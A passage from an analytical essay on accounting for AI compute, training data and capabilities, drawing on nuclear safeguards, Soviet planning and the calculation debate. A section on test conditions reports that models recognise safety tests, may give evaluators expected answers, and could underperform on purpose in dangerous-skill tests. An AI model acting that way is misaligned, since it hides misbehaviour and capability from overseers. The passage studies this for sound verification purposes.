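Recomputation could matter for the state laws too. A model might need 8 × 10^25 distinct operations while its developer's chips perform 1.2 × 10^26. New York's law covers a model "trained using a quantity of computing power greater than" 10^26 operations. This wording suggests that repeated operations count, but the law doesn't mention them, and a developer could reasonably leave them out.

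### Book stock and measured stock

Nuclear inspectors have worked with this kind of residual for decades, and they also call their account a material balance. A plant that handles plutonium keeps a running record of its stock, called the book inventory. From time to time it stops and measures what it actually has:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − measured closing stock

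If a plant starts with 100 kilograms of nuclear material, receives 800 and ships 780, its books show 120. If it then measures 117, 3 kilograms are unaccounted for. Scale errors and material stuck inside pipes can cause such a gap without any theft. Nuclear inspectors leave the difference in the account and ask whether measurement error is a likely explanation, whereas Gosplan's staff could make a balance close by changing a norm.

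They do this by estimating the standard error of the whole calculation. If errors follow a bell curve and inspectors raise an alarm whenever the missing amount exceeds 1.65 standard errors, a plant that has lost nothing will set off a false alarm 5 percent of the time. A loss of 3.3 standard errors will set off the alarm 95 percent of the time. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear plants, treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as enough for a bomb. To detect a loss of that size reliably, the standard error must be below about 2.4 kilograms. A plant that handles 8,000 kilograms a year with an error of 1 percent has a standard error of 80 kilograms, so its yearly balance would reliably reveal only losses of more than about 260 kilograms. This is one reason inspectors also use seals and cameras.

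The same arithmetic shows how accurate compute accounting would have to be. If a site performs 10^26 operations and the standard error is 5 percent, or 5 × 10^24 operations, inspectors could reliably detect only hidden runs of at least 1.65 × 10^25 operations. Detecting a run at the EU threshold would require a standard error of no more than 3 percent.

Accounts for a whole company would have to be far more accurate to reveal a single training run. The chips OpenAI was estimated to be using at the end of 2025 could perform roughly 2 × 10^28 operations in a year at 40 percent of their 16-bit peak. A one percent error in that total would be 2 × 10^26 operations, equal to two training runs at New York's threshold, so a yearly balance for the whole company would be of little use for finding one run. Inspectors would need separate accounts for each site and for short periods, much as nuclear inspectors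 divide large plants into areas with a balance for each. Separate accounts will help less as developers learn to train one model across several sites, and they won't remove errors that every site shares, such as a wrong assumption about utilisation.

Nuclear fuel rods and fuel assemblies have serial numbers, so inspectors can count them, and any missing item needs an explanation. Powders and liquids have to be weighed or sampled, so some material is always unaccounted for. Chips can be counted like fuel assemblies, but the operations they perform have to be measured, more like a liquid. A registry of chips should therefore balance exactly, apart from clerical mistakes and chips in transit, while accounts of compute will never balance exactly.

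Scher and Thiergart argue that countries worried about dangerous AI would have to take chips about as seriously as nuclear materials. Production of both is concentrated, and they say fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced chips. But lost chips are harder to find than lost uranium because they give off no radiation and look like any other computer equipment from a distance.

Another difference is that nuclear inspectors can return and measure the stock again. Baker and colleagues note that the IAEA often responds to ambiguous findings by having a plant redo its physical inventory, which is slow and expensive. Inspectors can recount chips but not the chip-hours used last month, so if the operator kept poor records, the evidence is gone. The threshold for plutonium has also stayed at eight kilograms for decades, whereas the amount of compute that matters falls as better algorithms let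 developers build a given model with less. A residual that was harmless in 2024 might not be in 2027.

### Registries, counts and sensors

Two assessments rate how ready these methods are. Scher and Thiergart give each one a level of feasibility and a development time, and assume that governments strongly want an agreement. Ansari rates technical readiness, from deployable now to speculative:

| Method | Scher and Thiergart | Ansari |
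|---|---|---|
| Registry of chips and their owners | High, under 1 year | Near-term |
| Inspecting sites and counting chips | High, under 1 year | Deployable now |
| Measuring power | High, under 2 years, if inspectors first see the code | Deployable now for rough detection |
| Compute accounting | Medium, under 1 year | Not rated separately |
| Re-running parts of a declared run | Medium, 1–5 years | Needs research |
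| Secure meters on or beside chips | Medium, 2–5 years | Needs research |

Both find that counting chips is easier than establishing what the chips did. Current H100s have counters for operations and power, but their designers meant them for finding faults, not for producing evidence that a suspicious government would trust. Ansari cites an estimate that secure versions would take 18 months to 4 years to develop and another 4 years to spread widely.

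A registry records chips as companies make, sell and move them, while a census counts the chips present on one date. They work best together, because a census can find errors in the registry, and inspectors can use the registry to check what they should find. In *Part III*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) propose that an international body register chip factories and data centres as well as chips. New chips would be easier to register than existing ones. Scher and Thiergart point out that millions of AI chips already exist, and they knew of no central record of them.

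Inspectors can check a chip registry by examining a random sample. Suppose a registry lists 100,000 chips at a site and 1,000 of them are missing. If inspectors choose 300 serial numbers at random and ask to see those chips, the chance that at least one is missing is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95 percent. If only 100 chips are missing, the chance falls to 26 percent. Aarne and Petrie do a similar calculation for tampering at the factory: testing one device in a thousand would have a 63 percent chance of catching a batch of 1,000 compromised devices. Sampling from a registry can't detect chips that nobody registered.

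How much checking is needed depends on the rule. Baker and colleagues observe that a cap on the chips a company owns requires only a list of its chips and a search for undeclared sites. Inspectors would not need to know what the chips were used for. This is also much easier for companies to accept, because a list of data centres is less valuable to a rival than training code. The United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were, though neither would have handed over its weapon designs.

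Inspectors who find an unexplained residual could investigate before accusing anyone. Baker and colleagues suggest that they first ask for clarification, then examine the site more closely, and demand more intrusive access only if that fails. In extreme cases, they could ask the operator to switch off its chips during the investigation, though this would be very costly for a company that might be innocent.

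### Evidence that Gosplan did not have

Gosplan mostly checked factories' figures against norms based on what factories had reported earlier. The state bank's payment records were more independent, but the state owned the buyer, the seller and the bank, and local officials could make both sides' records of a transaction match. Many of the companies that do business with an AI developer have their own reasons to keep accurate records. A utility that recorded too little electricity would lose money, and so would a cloud company that billed for too few chip-hours.

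If a developer declares 50,000 H100s at a site and the electricity meter shows 70 megawatts, the site is using 1.4 kilowatts per chip, which is plausible with servers and cooling included. If the developer declared only 30,000 chips, the same reading would mean 2.3 kilowatts per chip, and inspectors would want to know what else was using the power. The seller's delivery records could then show how many chips had arrived.

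Satellite images can show a new building, its cooling equipment and its grid connection. Scher and Thiergart warn that analysts using these images probably couldn't distinguish AI data centres from others, and might even confuse data centres with other industrial buildings. Power measurements can't distinguish AI training from climate modelling, and Ansari found no published study of how often they would wrongly indicate training. Cloud companies' records are more specific because they include the chip type and hours used. Researchers have used such data to recognise AI training with 95 percent accuracy, but only when the operator was not trying to disguise it.

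Employees are another source, as they were in the Soviet cases of hidden reserves. Large AI projects involve hundreds of people, and California's law protects those who report violations. But Baker and colleagues say it is unclear how well whistleblowing works, because that depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are.

Outside evidence is weakest when a developer supplies its own computing. Inspectors could compare OpenAI's and Anthropic's figures with those of the cloud companies that bill them. For Google, TSMC could confirm roughly how many chips it made for the company, and utilities could confirm how much electricity the sites drew, but neither could tell an inspector how Google divides the chips between DeepMind and its search engine.

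## Whether data and capabilities can be put in a balance at all

Steel has four properties that Gosplan's staff could take for granted. When a tractor factory uses a ton of steel, nobody else can use that ton. Everyone can measure steel in tons. A hundred tons in one warehouse and 50 in another make 150. A tractor needs about as much steel this year as last year, so planners could work out the demand for steel from the target for tractors. The table turns these properties into four conditions for a balance and applies them to AI. The conditions are an inference from Soviet practice, not an established test.

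| Condition | Chips | Data | Capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only one party at a time can use a given amount | Yes | No | No |
| Everyone can measure in the same unit | Roughly, in H100e | Not in tokens | Only on a fitted scale |
| Amounts add up | Yes | Only after removing overlap | No |
| The inputs needed for one unit stay stable | Within one chip generation | No | No |

Chips fit in a balance fairly well. Two customers can take turns on a chip, but they can't both use the same hour. Although the H100e measure ignores memory, it gives every chip a definite conversion rate. A given chip model also needs a fixed number of memory stacks and a known amount of packaging, so Epoch AI could check its chip estimates against the supply of parts.

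### Training data

Because developers can train on the same web pages without using them up, the size of one developer's collection says nothing about how much is left for the others. Suppose developer A trains on 12 trillion tokens and developer B on 10 trillion, and 8 trillion tokens of this text are the same. The two collections add up to 22 trillion tokens, but the amount of different text, called the union, is much smaller:

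union = A + B − overlap = 12 + 10 − 8 = 14 trillion tokens

An accountant who knew only the two totals could conclude only that the union was between 12 and 22 trillion tokens. More developers make the problem worse. If five developers each have the same 8 trillion tokens plus 2 trillion of their own, their collections add up to 50 trillion tokens but contain only 18 trillion different ones. When the overlaps are less regular, the accountant would need the overlap for every pair of developers, every group of three, and so on, which comes to 26 overlaps for five developers.

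Developers could avoid this by giving an independent office a fingerprint of each document, a short code calculated from its text. The office could then count the different codes without reading the documents. But two developers' exact fingerprints of the same web page would differ if one stripped the menus and the other left them in. The office would need a rule for when two versions are the same document, and its total would depend on that rule.

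Tokens are also a poor common unit, because developers split text into tokens with different software. OpenAI changed its software between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), so even one company's counts from different years may not match. Counting characters would solve this, but it wouldn't settle how to count repeated data. A developer that trains on the same 5 trillion tokens four times could truthfully report either 5 trillion or 20 trillion.

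Some data is a little more like steel. If a publisher sells one developer an exclusive licence to its archive, no rival has the right to train on it, so only that developer should list it. Training doesn't use up the archive, though, so an accountant would have nothing to subtract on the uses side.

The EU's AI Act also requires developers to publish a summary of each general-purpose model's training content, following a template that the European Commission issued in July 2025. Developers must give the size of the data in broad ranges, name the large public datasets they used, and state whether they used licensed data, their customers' data or AI-generated text. Large companies must also list the top 10 percent of the internet domains they scraped, ranked by amount of content.

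Two of these summaries could show that both developers had collected pages from the same newspaper, which serves one of the rule's main purposes, helping copyright holders. But the summaries can't show how much text the developers share. The ranges for text are under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and over 10 trillion, so collections of 11 trillion and 40 trillion tokens look the same. The list of domains doesn't have to give the amount taken from each one, and its length depends on how many domains the developer visited. A developer that visited a million domains lists 100,000 of them, and one that visited 50,000 lists 5,000, so the same newspaper could appear in one list and not the other even if both developers copied all of it. The summaries therefore allow a rough comparison of sources, but they don't contain enough information to calculate a union or even a reliable sum.

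### Comparing capabilities and adding them

Capability scores can be compared, with some effort, but adding them produces a meaningless number. In the same way, we can say that one room is warmer than another, but adding the temperatures of two rooms at 20 degrees doesn't give us 40 degrees of warmth.

The effort is necessary because models often take different tests, and a test stops being useful once most models score close to 0 or 100 percent. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put models and tests on one scale with a simple formula:

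expected score = σ(α × (C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the difficulty of the test, and α is how sharply scores on that test rise with capability. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 100 percent. A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty should score 50 percent.

Here is an invented example with α set to 1 and the difficulty of the easy test set to 0:

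| | Easy test | Middle test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 73% | 27% | Not taken |
| Model B | Not taken | 73% | 50% |

Model A's score on the easy test puts its capability at 1. A's score on the middle test puts that test's difficulty at 2, and model B's score on the same test puts B's capability at 3. B scored 50 percent on the hard test, so that test's difficulty is also 3. Model A never took the hard test, but the formula predicts a score of about 12 percent. Ho and colleagues fitted all the capabilities and difficulties at once, using 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Epoch AI uses the method, with the numbers rescaled, to keep a running comparison of models in its *Epoch Capabilities Index*.

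Rescaling is harmless because the scores do not determine where zero is or how large a unit is. If someone added 10 to every capability and every difficulty, the formula would predict the same test results. The gap between models A and B would still be 2, but their sum would rise from 4 to 24, so the sum can't measure anything about the models. Ratios also depend on the scale, so it is meaningless to say that one model is some percentage more capable than another. On the original paper's scale, OpenAI's o3 scores 2.51 and GPT-4o scores 1.77, a difference of 42 percent. On Anthropic's internal version of the index, they score 149 and 127, as Faisal reports in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (2026), a difference of only 17 percent.

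The closest thing to a total would be the number of tasks that at least one model can do. If one model solves 60 of 100 tasks and another solves 50, together they solve between 60 and 100, depending, as with data, on the overlap. The index can't show this overlap because Ho and colleagues used each model's average score on a benchmark rather than its answers to individual questions.

Capabilities don't stay with one party either. A developer can run as many copies of a model as its chips allow, and if it publishes the model's files, other companies gain the capability without the developer losing it.

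Even for comparison, a single number leaves out differences in what models do well. Claude models did better than the formula predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images, while some of Google's Gemini models showed the opposite pattern. The choice of benchmarks also raises the problem of aggregation weights again, because splitting one benchmark into two halves of similar difficulty doubles its influence on the index without any change in the models.

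### Measuring capability in hours

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, uses a unit that is easier to picture, the time horizon. It pays skilled people to do tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, records how long they take, and has AI models attempt the same tasks. It then fits a curve showing how a model's chance of success falls as the tasks get longer for people. If a model succeeds at 90 percent of 15-minute tasks, 75 percent of one-hour tasks, 50 percent of four-hour tasks and 25 percent of 16-hour tasks, its 50 percent time horizon is four hours. Those four hours are the time people need to do the task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

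In November 2026, the best public models reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks, according to Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. The two measures of capability agree fairly well where both exist. Ho and colleagues fitted a formula to convert one into the other, and it gives GPT-5 a horizon of about three hours, compared with the 2 hours and 17 minutes that METR measured.

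Time horizons are measured in hours, but they can't be added. Two models with ten-hour horizons don't make a model with a 20-hour horizon. Similarly, METR points out that a thousand one-hour mathematics problems are not a 1,000-hour task, because a thousand people could each solve one. Tenfold increases in horizon aren't all equally hard either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 models on 228 tasks and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

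METR's estimate of how fast time horizons are growing is more reliable than its estimates of the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested the effect of errors in METR's figures for human working times. A consistent error as large as the usual difference between people would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3, but no version of the analysis changed the doubling time by as much as 10 percent. Changing the tasks has a larger effect on the doubling time. When METR (2026) moved to a bigger set of tasks in January, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131.

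Capability estimates are least certain for the newest models, which a government would most want to know about. In early 2026, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95 percent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that the model could already do nearly everything in the test, and that METR had to guess how long people would need for many of the longest tasks.

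### Test conditions and missing models

A score also depends on the setup, meaning the tools, memory and instructions the evaluator gives the model. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 percent on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 with the standard setup and 100 percent with one adapted to OpenAI's models. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the test, verified the perfect score. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79 percent with the standard setup, according to Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. So Astra is almost 9 points behind Fable with the standard setup, but 21 points ahead in a list of the best published scores.

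An account should probably include scores from both a common setup, which makes comparisons fairer, and an adapted one, which better shows what a determined user could get out of the model. It should also record the setup used for each score, because the score is hard to interpret without it.

Models can also recognise that they are in a test. When the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 for unwanted behaviour, the model considered that it might be in such a test in 96 percent of cases, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). OpenAI has noticed something similar in its newer models, and AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) explains that such a model may give the answers evaluators expect.

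A result may still be right when the model suspects it is being tested, but the suspicion could hide a lot of misbehaviour. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2 of 100 tests. If it recognised 90 of them as tests and behaved perfectly in all 90, both failures came from the other 10. Its failure rate when it suspects nothing is then 20 percent, ten times the recorded rate. AISI's finding is about tests of behaviour, and it is less clear how often suspicion affects tests of skill. If a model did worse on purpose in a test of dangerous skills, its recorded capability would be too low, and repeating the test would not correct the error.

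The largest gap in public accounts is unreleased models. METR publishes time horizons only for public models and warns that its list is not a complete record of the most capable ones. Anthropic's December 2026 charts include three internal models from August, September and November. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that the November model scored well above Fable 5.2, the strongest model Anthropic had released. Earlier in the year, an unreleased Anthropic model scored 62.8 percent on a test of whether models can substitute for the company's researchers, compared with 50.3 percent for Mythos 5, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*.

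Outside evaluators with inside access can fill only part of this gap. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers.

Double entry can't help much with capabilities. A chip in a locked warehouse still appears in its maker's sales records, but an unreleased model has no supplier or customer whose records would reveal it. Electricity and cloud bills might show that a large training run took place, but not how capable the resulting model was.

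### How much compute a capability takes

If a given capability always took the same amount of compute, accountants could work around missing models by estimating what a developer had built from the chips it used. This was a reasonable hope for some years. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) describes how scaling laws, formulas fitted to earlier training runs, let regulators roughly predict a new model's capabilities from the resources that went into it.

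But the amount of compute needed keeps falling as developers find better training methods. Ho and colleagues estimate the speed of this with a second formula:

C = k × log F + b

F is training compute in FLOP, k is how much capability rises with compute, and b is the quality of the algorithms. To find k, they used three families of Meta's Llama models, because within each family the training method stayed the same while the compute varied. The average was 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell each year by a factor of

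e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

The uncertainty is large. The full range is from 1, meaning no improvement, to 50, mainly because the three Llama families give different values of k. Here is what three of the estimates imply for a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today:

| Basis of the estimate | Yearly gain | FLOP needed after two years | Time until a tenth of the compute is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 4-fold | 6 × 10^24 | 20 months |
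| Average of the families | 6-fold | 3 × 10^24 | 15 months |
| Llama 3.1 | 20-fold | 2.5 × 10^23 | 9 months |

Ho and colleagues distrust the highest figure, but had no strong reason to leave it out.

If training efficiency improves sixfold a year, a legal threshold of 10^26 FLOP quickly loses its original meaning. After 15 months, a developer could stay just below it and build a model that would have taken 10^27 FLOP when the law was written. After three years, that figure would be about 2 × 10^28. A government could lower the threshold sixfold every year, but after three years it would be at about 5 × 10^23 FLOP, which 100 H100s could perform in five months. Far more organisations could reach that level, and inspectors would have to watch them all.

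The threshold already seems to have lost some of its meaning. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. Kaplan, who is Anthropic's chief science officer, adds that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years and that public estimates of the models' training compute were typically too high. An analyst could make that mistake by using an outdated coefficient. If a new model matches one that took 3 × 10^26 FLOP a year ago, the analyst might assume it took the same compute, when about 5 × 10^25 would have been enough.

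*backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on LessWrong, calls the disclosure bad news for international agreements that rely on verifying compute, such as Plan A. The worry is fair, but Kaplan's statement covers only most of the models. A reply points out that the strongest ones may well have used more than 10^26. If so, the threshold would still catch a few of the most important models but miss many that are not far behind.

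Even in a single year, the coefficient depends on how a developer trains its models. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text, and developers measure its errors as pretraining loss, where lower is better. Reinforcement learning then rewards the model for solving problems. Faisal gives Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's version of the index |
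|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |

The first three models have almost the same loss but very different scores, and GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss but scores below o1 and o3. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in November 2026 that developers use loss as a shared measure and agree on limits based partly on it. A limit based only on loss could have stopped GPT-4.5 and let the more capable o3 through. Developers also measure loss on their own texts and in their own units, so for now outsiders can compare only the shapes of their loss curves. Testing every model on the same hidden text would solve much of that problem, but the results would still show little about the effects of reinforcement learning.

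### What a capability account could do

A capability account can be useful even if its entries can't be added together. The best argument for one is that compute no longer predicts capability well, so someone has to measure capability directly. An account based on running the same tests on every leading model, including internal ones, could show which developer was ahead and by roughly how much. Governments could also use it as a warning that progress was speeding up.

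OpenAI's loss figures show how useful early warning might be. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that the loss of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. OpenAI published the figures in November, so the public learned of the change about nine months after it began. Quarterly reports might have revealed it by the summer. The evidence is limited because the test used only a small amount of text, taken from OpenAI's own code. According to Mowshowitz, who doubts the claim, the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the sudden change is a measurement artefact.

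Ho and colleagues used simulated data to test their index as an alarm. When the pace of progress suddenly doubled, they could usually detect it within two or three months, but they got a false alarm in 38 percent of the simulations in which nothing had changed. Suppose a real acceleration occurs in one period out of five and the alarm never misses one. In 100 periods there would be 20 true alarms and about 30 false ones, so only about 40 percent of alarms would be real. An alarm with that record is good enough to justify asking developers questions, which is how Ho and colleagues recommend using it, but it is a poor basis for stopping anyone's work automatically.

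Kaplan favours a broader set of measures over a limit on loss alone. According to Faisal, the set would include a capability index that covers all stages of training, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and an estimate of how much AI speeds up AI research. Outside auditors would work inside the companies to verify the figures. That would deal with the missing models better than outsiders can now, provided the auditors could publish enough. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes giving outside evaluators about as much access as the company's own risk assessors have.

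Auditors would also have to choose the test setup themselves, because a developer that wanted to avoid legal duties could submit its model with poor tools. They would need to replace the tests regularly, and each new set could change the trend, as it did for METR. Running the old and new tests side by side for a while would at least show how much of the change came from the tests.

A harder objection is that tests may not measure what matters. Time horizons come mostly from tasks whose answers a computer can check. When METR asked models to design new evaluations for its researchers, its staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), Naam compares horizons estimated from benchmarks with figures OpenAI and Google published about their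 internal work. The benchmark estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The tasks and definitions of success differ, so the benchmarks aren't necessarily wrong by that much.

A constant gap would matter little for measuring growth, just as Nove thought that cheating did not distort Soviet growth rates if it stayed equal from year to year. But Naam finds that between June and October 2026 OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than extrapolations from METR's chart suggest. If that continues, a capability account based on benchmarks would overstate both the level and the growth of what AI can do in real work.

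## Whether an account can be used to allocate compute, given modern data

A government with a reliable account of AI chips might also want to use it to decide who gets them, as Gosplan did with steel. Economists have argued since the 1920s, in what is known as the socialist calculation debate, about whether a central office can make such decisions well. The debate concerned whole economies, so only some of its arguments apply to a single product like chips.

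### Prices, knowledge and computers

The Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises pointed out that producers can make most things in several ways, and that to find the least wasteful way they have to compare the value of different inputs. According to *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning*, he believed that only markets in privately owned capital goods produce the prices for this comparison. Suppose a developer can train a model on 10,000 chips in 100 days, or in 80 days with better network equipment. A balance in physical units shows that the equipment saves 200,000 chip-days, but not whether that justifies its cost. If chips rent for $2 an hour, the saving is worth $9.6 million.

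Oskar Lange, a Polish economist, replied in 1936 that planners could find suitable prices by trial and error. A Central Planning Board would set the prices of producer goods, raising them when goods ran short and lowering them when goods piled up. People would still choose their own jobs and buy consumer goods in real markets. Andreff (2026), in *Edmond Malinvaud and the theory of decentralised planning*, points out that Lange also described a system with rationing and assigned jobs. Lange thought its accounts could be consistent but would reflect bureaucrats' preferences, and he did not recommend it.

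Friedrich Hayek doubted that planners could get the information they needed. Much of it is local, hard to put into words, and out of date by the time it reaches the centre. Hayek later added that competition creates some of this knowledge, because nobody knows which method is best until several firms have tried different ones. Lange's board could correct the price of an existing product but could not price one that nobody had invented. AI has had similar surprises. A planner who judged models by pretraining loss would have preferred GPT-4.5 to o3, which was more capable.

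Later writers were more confident in computers. In 1993 Paul Cockshott and Allin Cottrell proposed using them to plan an economy in physical units, with labour time as a common measure. Samothrakis (2020) found in *Open Loop In Natura Economic Planning* that ordinary hardware could handle a plan with 50,000 industrial goods and 5,000 final goods. The computer would recalculate the plan every night from reports by factories and citizens.

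The statistician Cosma Shalizi was more pessimistic in a 2012 essay, *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You*. Finding the best plan is much harder than finding a consistent one, and the work grows faster than the number of variables. A computer that could solve a problem with 12 million variables in one second would need about 1,000 years to solve one with 12 billion. Shalizi also argued that people do not agree on what a plan should maximise. Problem size is hardly an obstacle to allocating AI chips, since there are only a few dozen important types and a small number of large buyers. But people would still disagree about aims, and no calculation can settle how to divide compute between medical research and coding assistants.

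Samothrakis accepts that Hayek's objection is still valid but thinks it is weaker for basic needs such as food and electricity, where demand changes slowly. This defence applies poorly to AI compute, whose best uses can change within months. The model also assumes that everyone has an interest in cooperating, so it leaves out Gosplan's biggest problem, which was that participants had reasons not to cooperate.

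### Planning by asking for a few figures

The French economist Edmond Malinvaud tried to design a plan that required less central knowledge. In a 1967 model, planners know the available resources and their own aims, and each enterprise knows its own technology. The planners announce prices, the enterprises reply with the quantities that would be most profitable, and the planners revise each price:

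new price = old price + ρ × (demand − supply)

The number ρ, which the planners fix in advance, controls how far the price moves. Prices can't fall below zero.

Suppose there are 100,000 chips to rent out. At $2 an hour, one developer wants 80,000 and another wants 60,000, so together they request 40,000 too many. If ρ adds 2 cents for every 1,000 excess chips requested, the next price is $2.80, and the requests fall to 72,000 and 48,000. After more rounds, the price settles near $3.60, where the developers want 64,000 and 36,000. The planners can find this price without knowing what either developer does with its chips.

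According to Andreff, Malinvaud warned that enterprises might report whatever figures benefited them most. If the first developer always understates its demand by 20,000 chips, the price settles at $2.80. The developer gets 52,000 chips instead of 64,000 but saves 80 cents an hour on each, and comes out about $34,000 an hour ahead. One buyer among thousands could not move the price this way, but a large AI developer could. Ordinary markets with few buyers have the same weakness.

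Malinvaud's method also relies on diminishing returns. A training run that needs 50,000 chips at once may be worth nothing with 40,000, so demand for chips could jump back and forth instead of settling. No government ever used the method, and Malinvaud thought that real planners could manage only a few rounds and should ask for few figures, because long questionnaires would encourage false answers.

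### A simulated planner against simulated markets

The most direct recent test is the simulation in *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning*, from June 2026. It ran a planner and two kinds of market in the same invented economies, each with 150 sectors and 140 firms. The planner estimated demand with an average error of about 3 percent, solved input-output equations, and gave essential goods priority. In the ordinary market, firms responded to changing prices over ten rounds. The other market, called a "meta-market", had smoother prices and more reserve supply. The program scored each system on 11 kinds of loss, including shortages, inequality, corruption and pollution, and combined the scores using 25 sets of weights.

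| Average loss (lower is better) | Planner | Ordinary market | Meta-market |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 main economies | 0.102 | 0.307 | 0.268 |
| 5 further economies | 0.110 | 0.313 | 0.270 |

The planner beat the meta-market in every economy and with every set of weights. A search for shocks that would reverse the result found none. In the closest case, the planner's loss was 0.237 and the meta-market's was 0.318.

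This is weak evidence for planning, for reasons the paper gives. In a typical simulated economy, 61 of the 150 sectors had no firm, because the program placed firms at random and new ones could not enter. The planner supplied every sector. It also had the full table of input coefficients, which the firms did not use, and it aimed to meet at least 94 percent of essential demand, one of the scored outcomes. The program fixed the planner's rights violations at zero. Despite its title, the study did not test polycentric planning, in which regional and other bodies make some decisions themselves.

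The simulation also tested false reports. Participants exaggerated their needs by 15 to 140 percent, and a penalty made this unprofitable. But the program gave the auditor a fairly accurate independent estimate of every need, so the auditor hardly needed the reports. Outsiders can estimate how many chips an AI developer has, but not how much its next experiment is worth.

The study's firmest result is that a computer solved the basic equations for 2,600 sectors in less than a hundredth of a second. Arithmetic would therefore not be the obstacle to allocating AI chips either.

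### Which objections apply to which task

Most of the calculation debate is about allocation, and a government could accept all of its arguments and still count chips. The sorting below is inferred from those arguments, since none of these economists wrote about AI accounts.

| Objection | Counting | Checking | Allocating |
|---|---|---|---|
| No market prices (Mises) | No | No | Yes, if quotas replace the market |
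| Local, changing knowledge (Hayek) | Slightly, as counts go out of date | Partly, as operators know best what ran | Yes |
| Knowledge created by competition (Hayek) | No | No | Yes |
| Too many calculations (Shalizi) | No | No | Hardly, with so few chip types and buyers |
| No agreed aim (Shalizi) | Only in choosing the unit | Only in defining a violation | Yes |
| False reports (Malinvaud) | Yes | Yes, without independent evidence | Yes, most of all |

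False reporting is the only objection that applies strongly to all three tasks. It also connects them, because a count becomes less reliable once someone uses it to allocate chips.

A government could avoid some of these problems by setting a total limit on compute and letting companies trade their shares of it. If it capped the leading developers at a combined 10 million H100e, it would have to decide how to divide the initial quotas, but not which research projects got the chips. A developer with a better use for them could buy quota from another. This would answer much of Mises's objection and some of Hayek's, though the government would still need to catch companies that ran more chips than they declared.

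### The export rule that depends on a balance

A US export rule of January 2026 already makes licensing decisions depend on something close to a material balance. Under the rule, companies can apply for licences to sell China chips up to the level of Nvidia's H200. They must certify that the sales will not delay US orders for their advanced chips or take factory capacity from similar or better chips for US users. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reviews the applications but gave no method for judging this. *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), from the think tank Institute for Progress (IFP), proposes one.

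For chips already in stock, the test is whether any US customer would buy them at the price offered to China, reportedly about $27,000. US online prices were $30,000 to $34,000, but large buyers may have paid less. The demand figures also conflict. Quarterly sales of H100s and H200s fell from 791,000 in the third quarter of 2024 to 23,000 at the end of 2025, while the rent for an H200 rose from about $3.20 to $4.00 an hour. IFP considered the public evidence of diversion weak.

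For newly made chips, the method has three conditions. The Chinese and US orders must share an input, that input must be scarce, and it would otherwise have gone into chips for US customers. IFP found strong evidence for all three in 2026. An H200 uses six stacks of fast memory and Nvidia's newer B200 uses eight, so

100,000 H200s × 6 ÷ 8 = 75,000 B200s

IFP calculates that the United States would lose 1.7 times as much computing power as China gained. With the weight that Epoch AI gives the B200, the ratio would be about 1.9. Both figures are maximums because they assume that memory makers can't increase production. If they could make half of the additional stacks, the United States would lose only 37,500 B200s, and China would gain slightly more computing power than that.

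A balance can show that two chips share a scarce input, but not what would have happened to the memory without the Chinese order. The best evidence on that question is that Nvidia reportedly moved production capacity from H200s to its newest chips in March 2026 to meet US demand. Order books are less reliable. TSMC's chief executive said demand for one advanced process was three times its capacity, but customers who expect rationing may pad their orders. Some customers reportedly offered to pay double, which is stronger evidence of demand.

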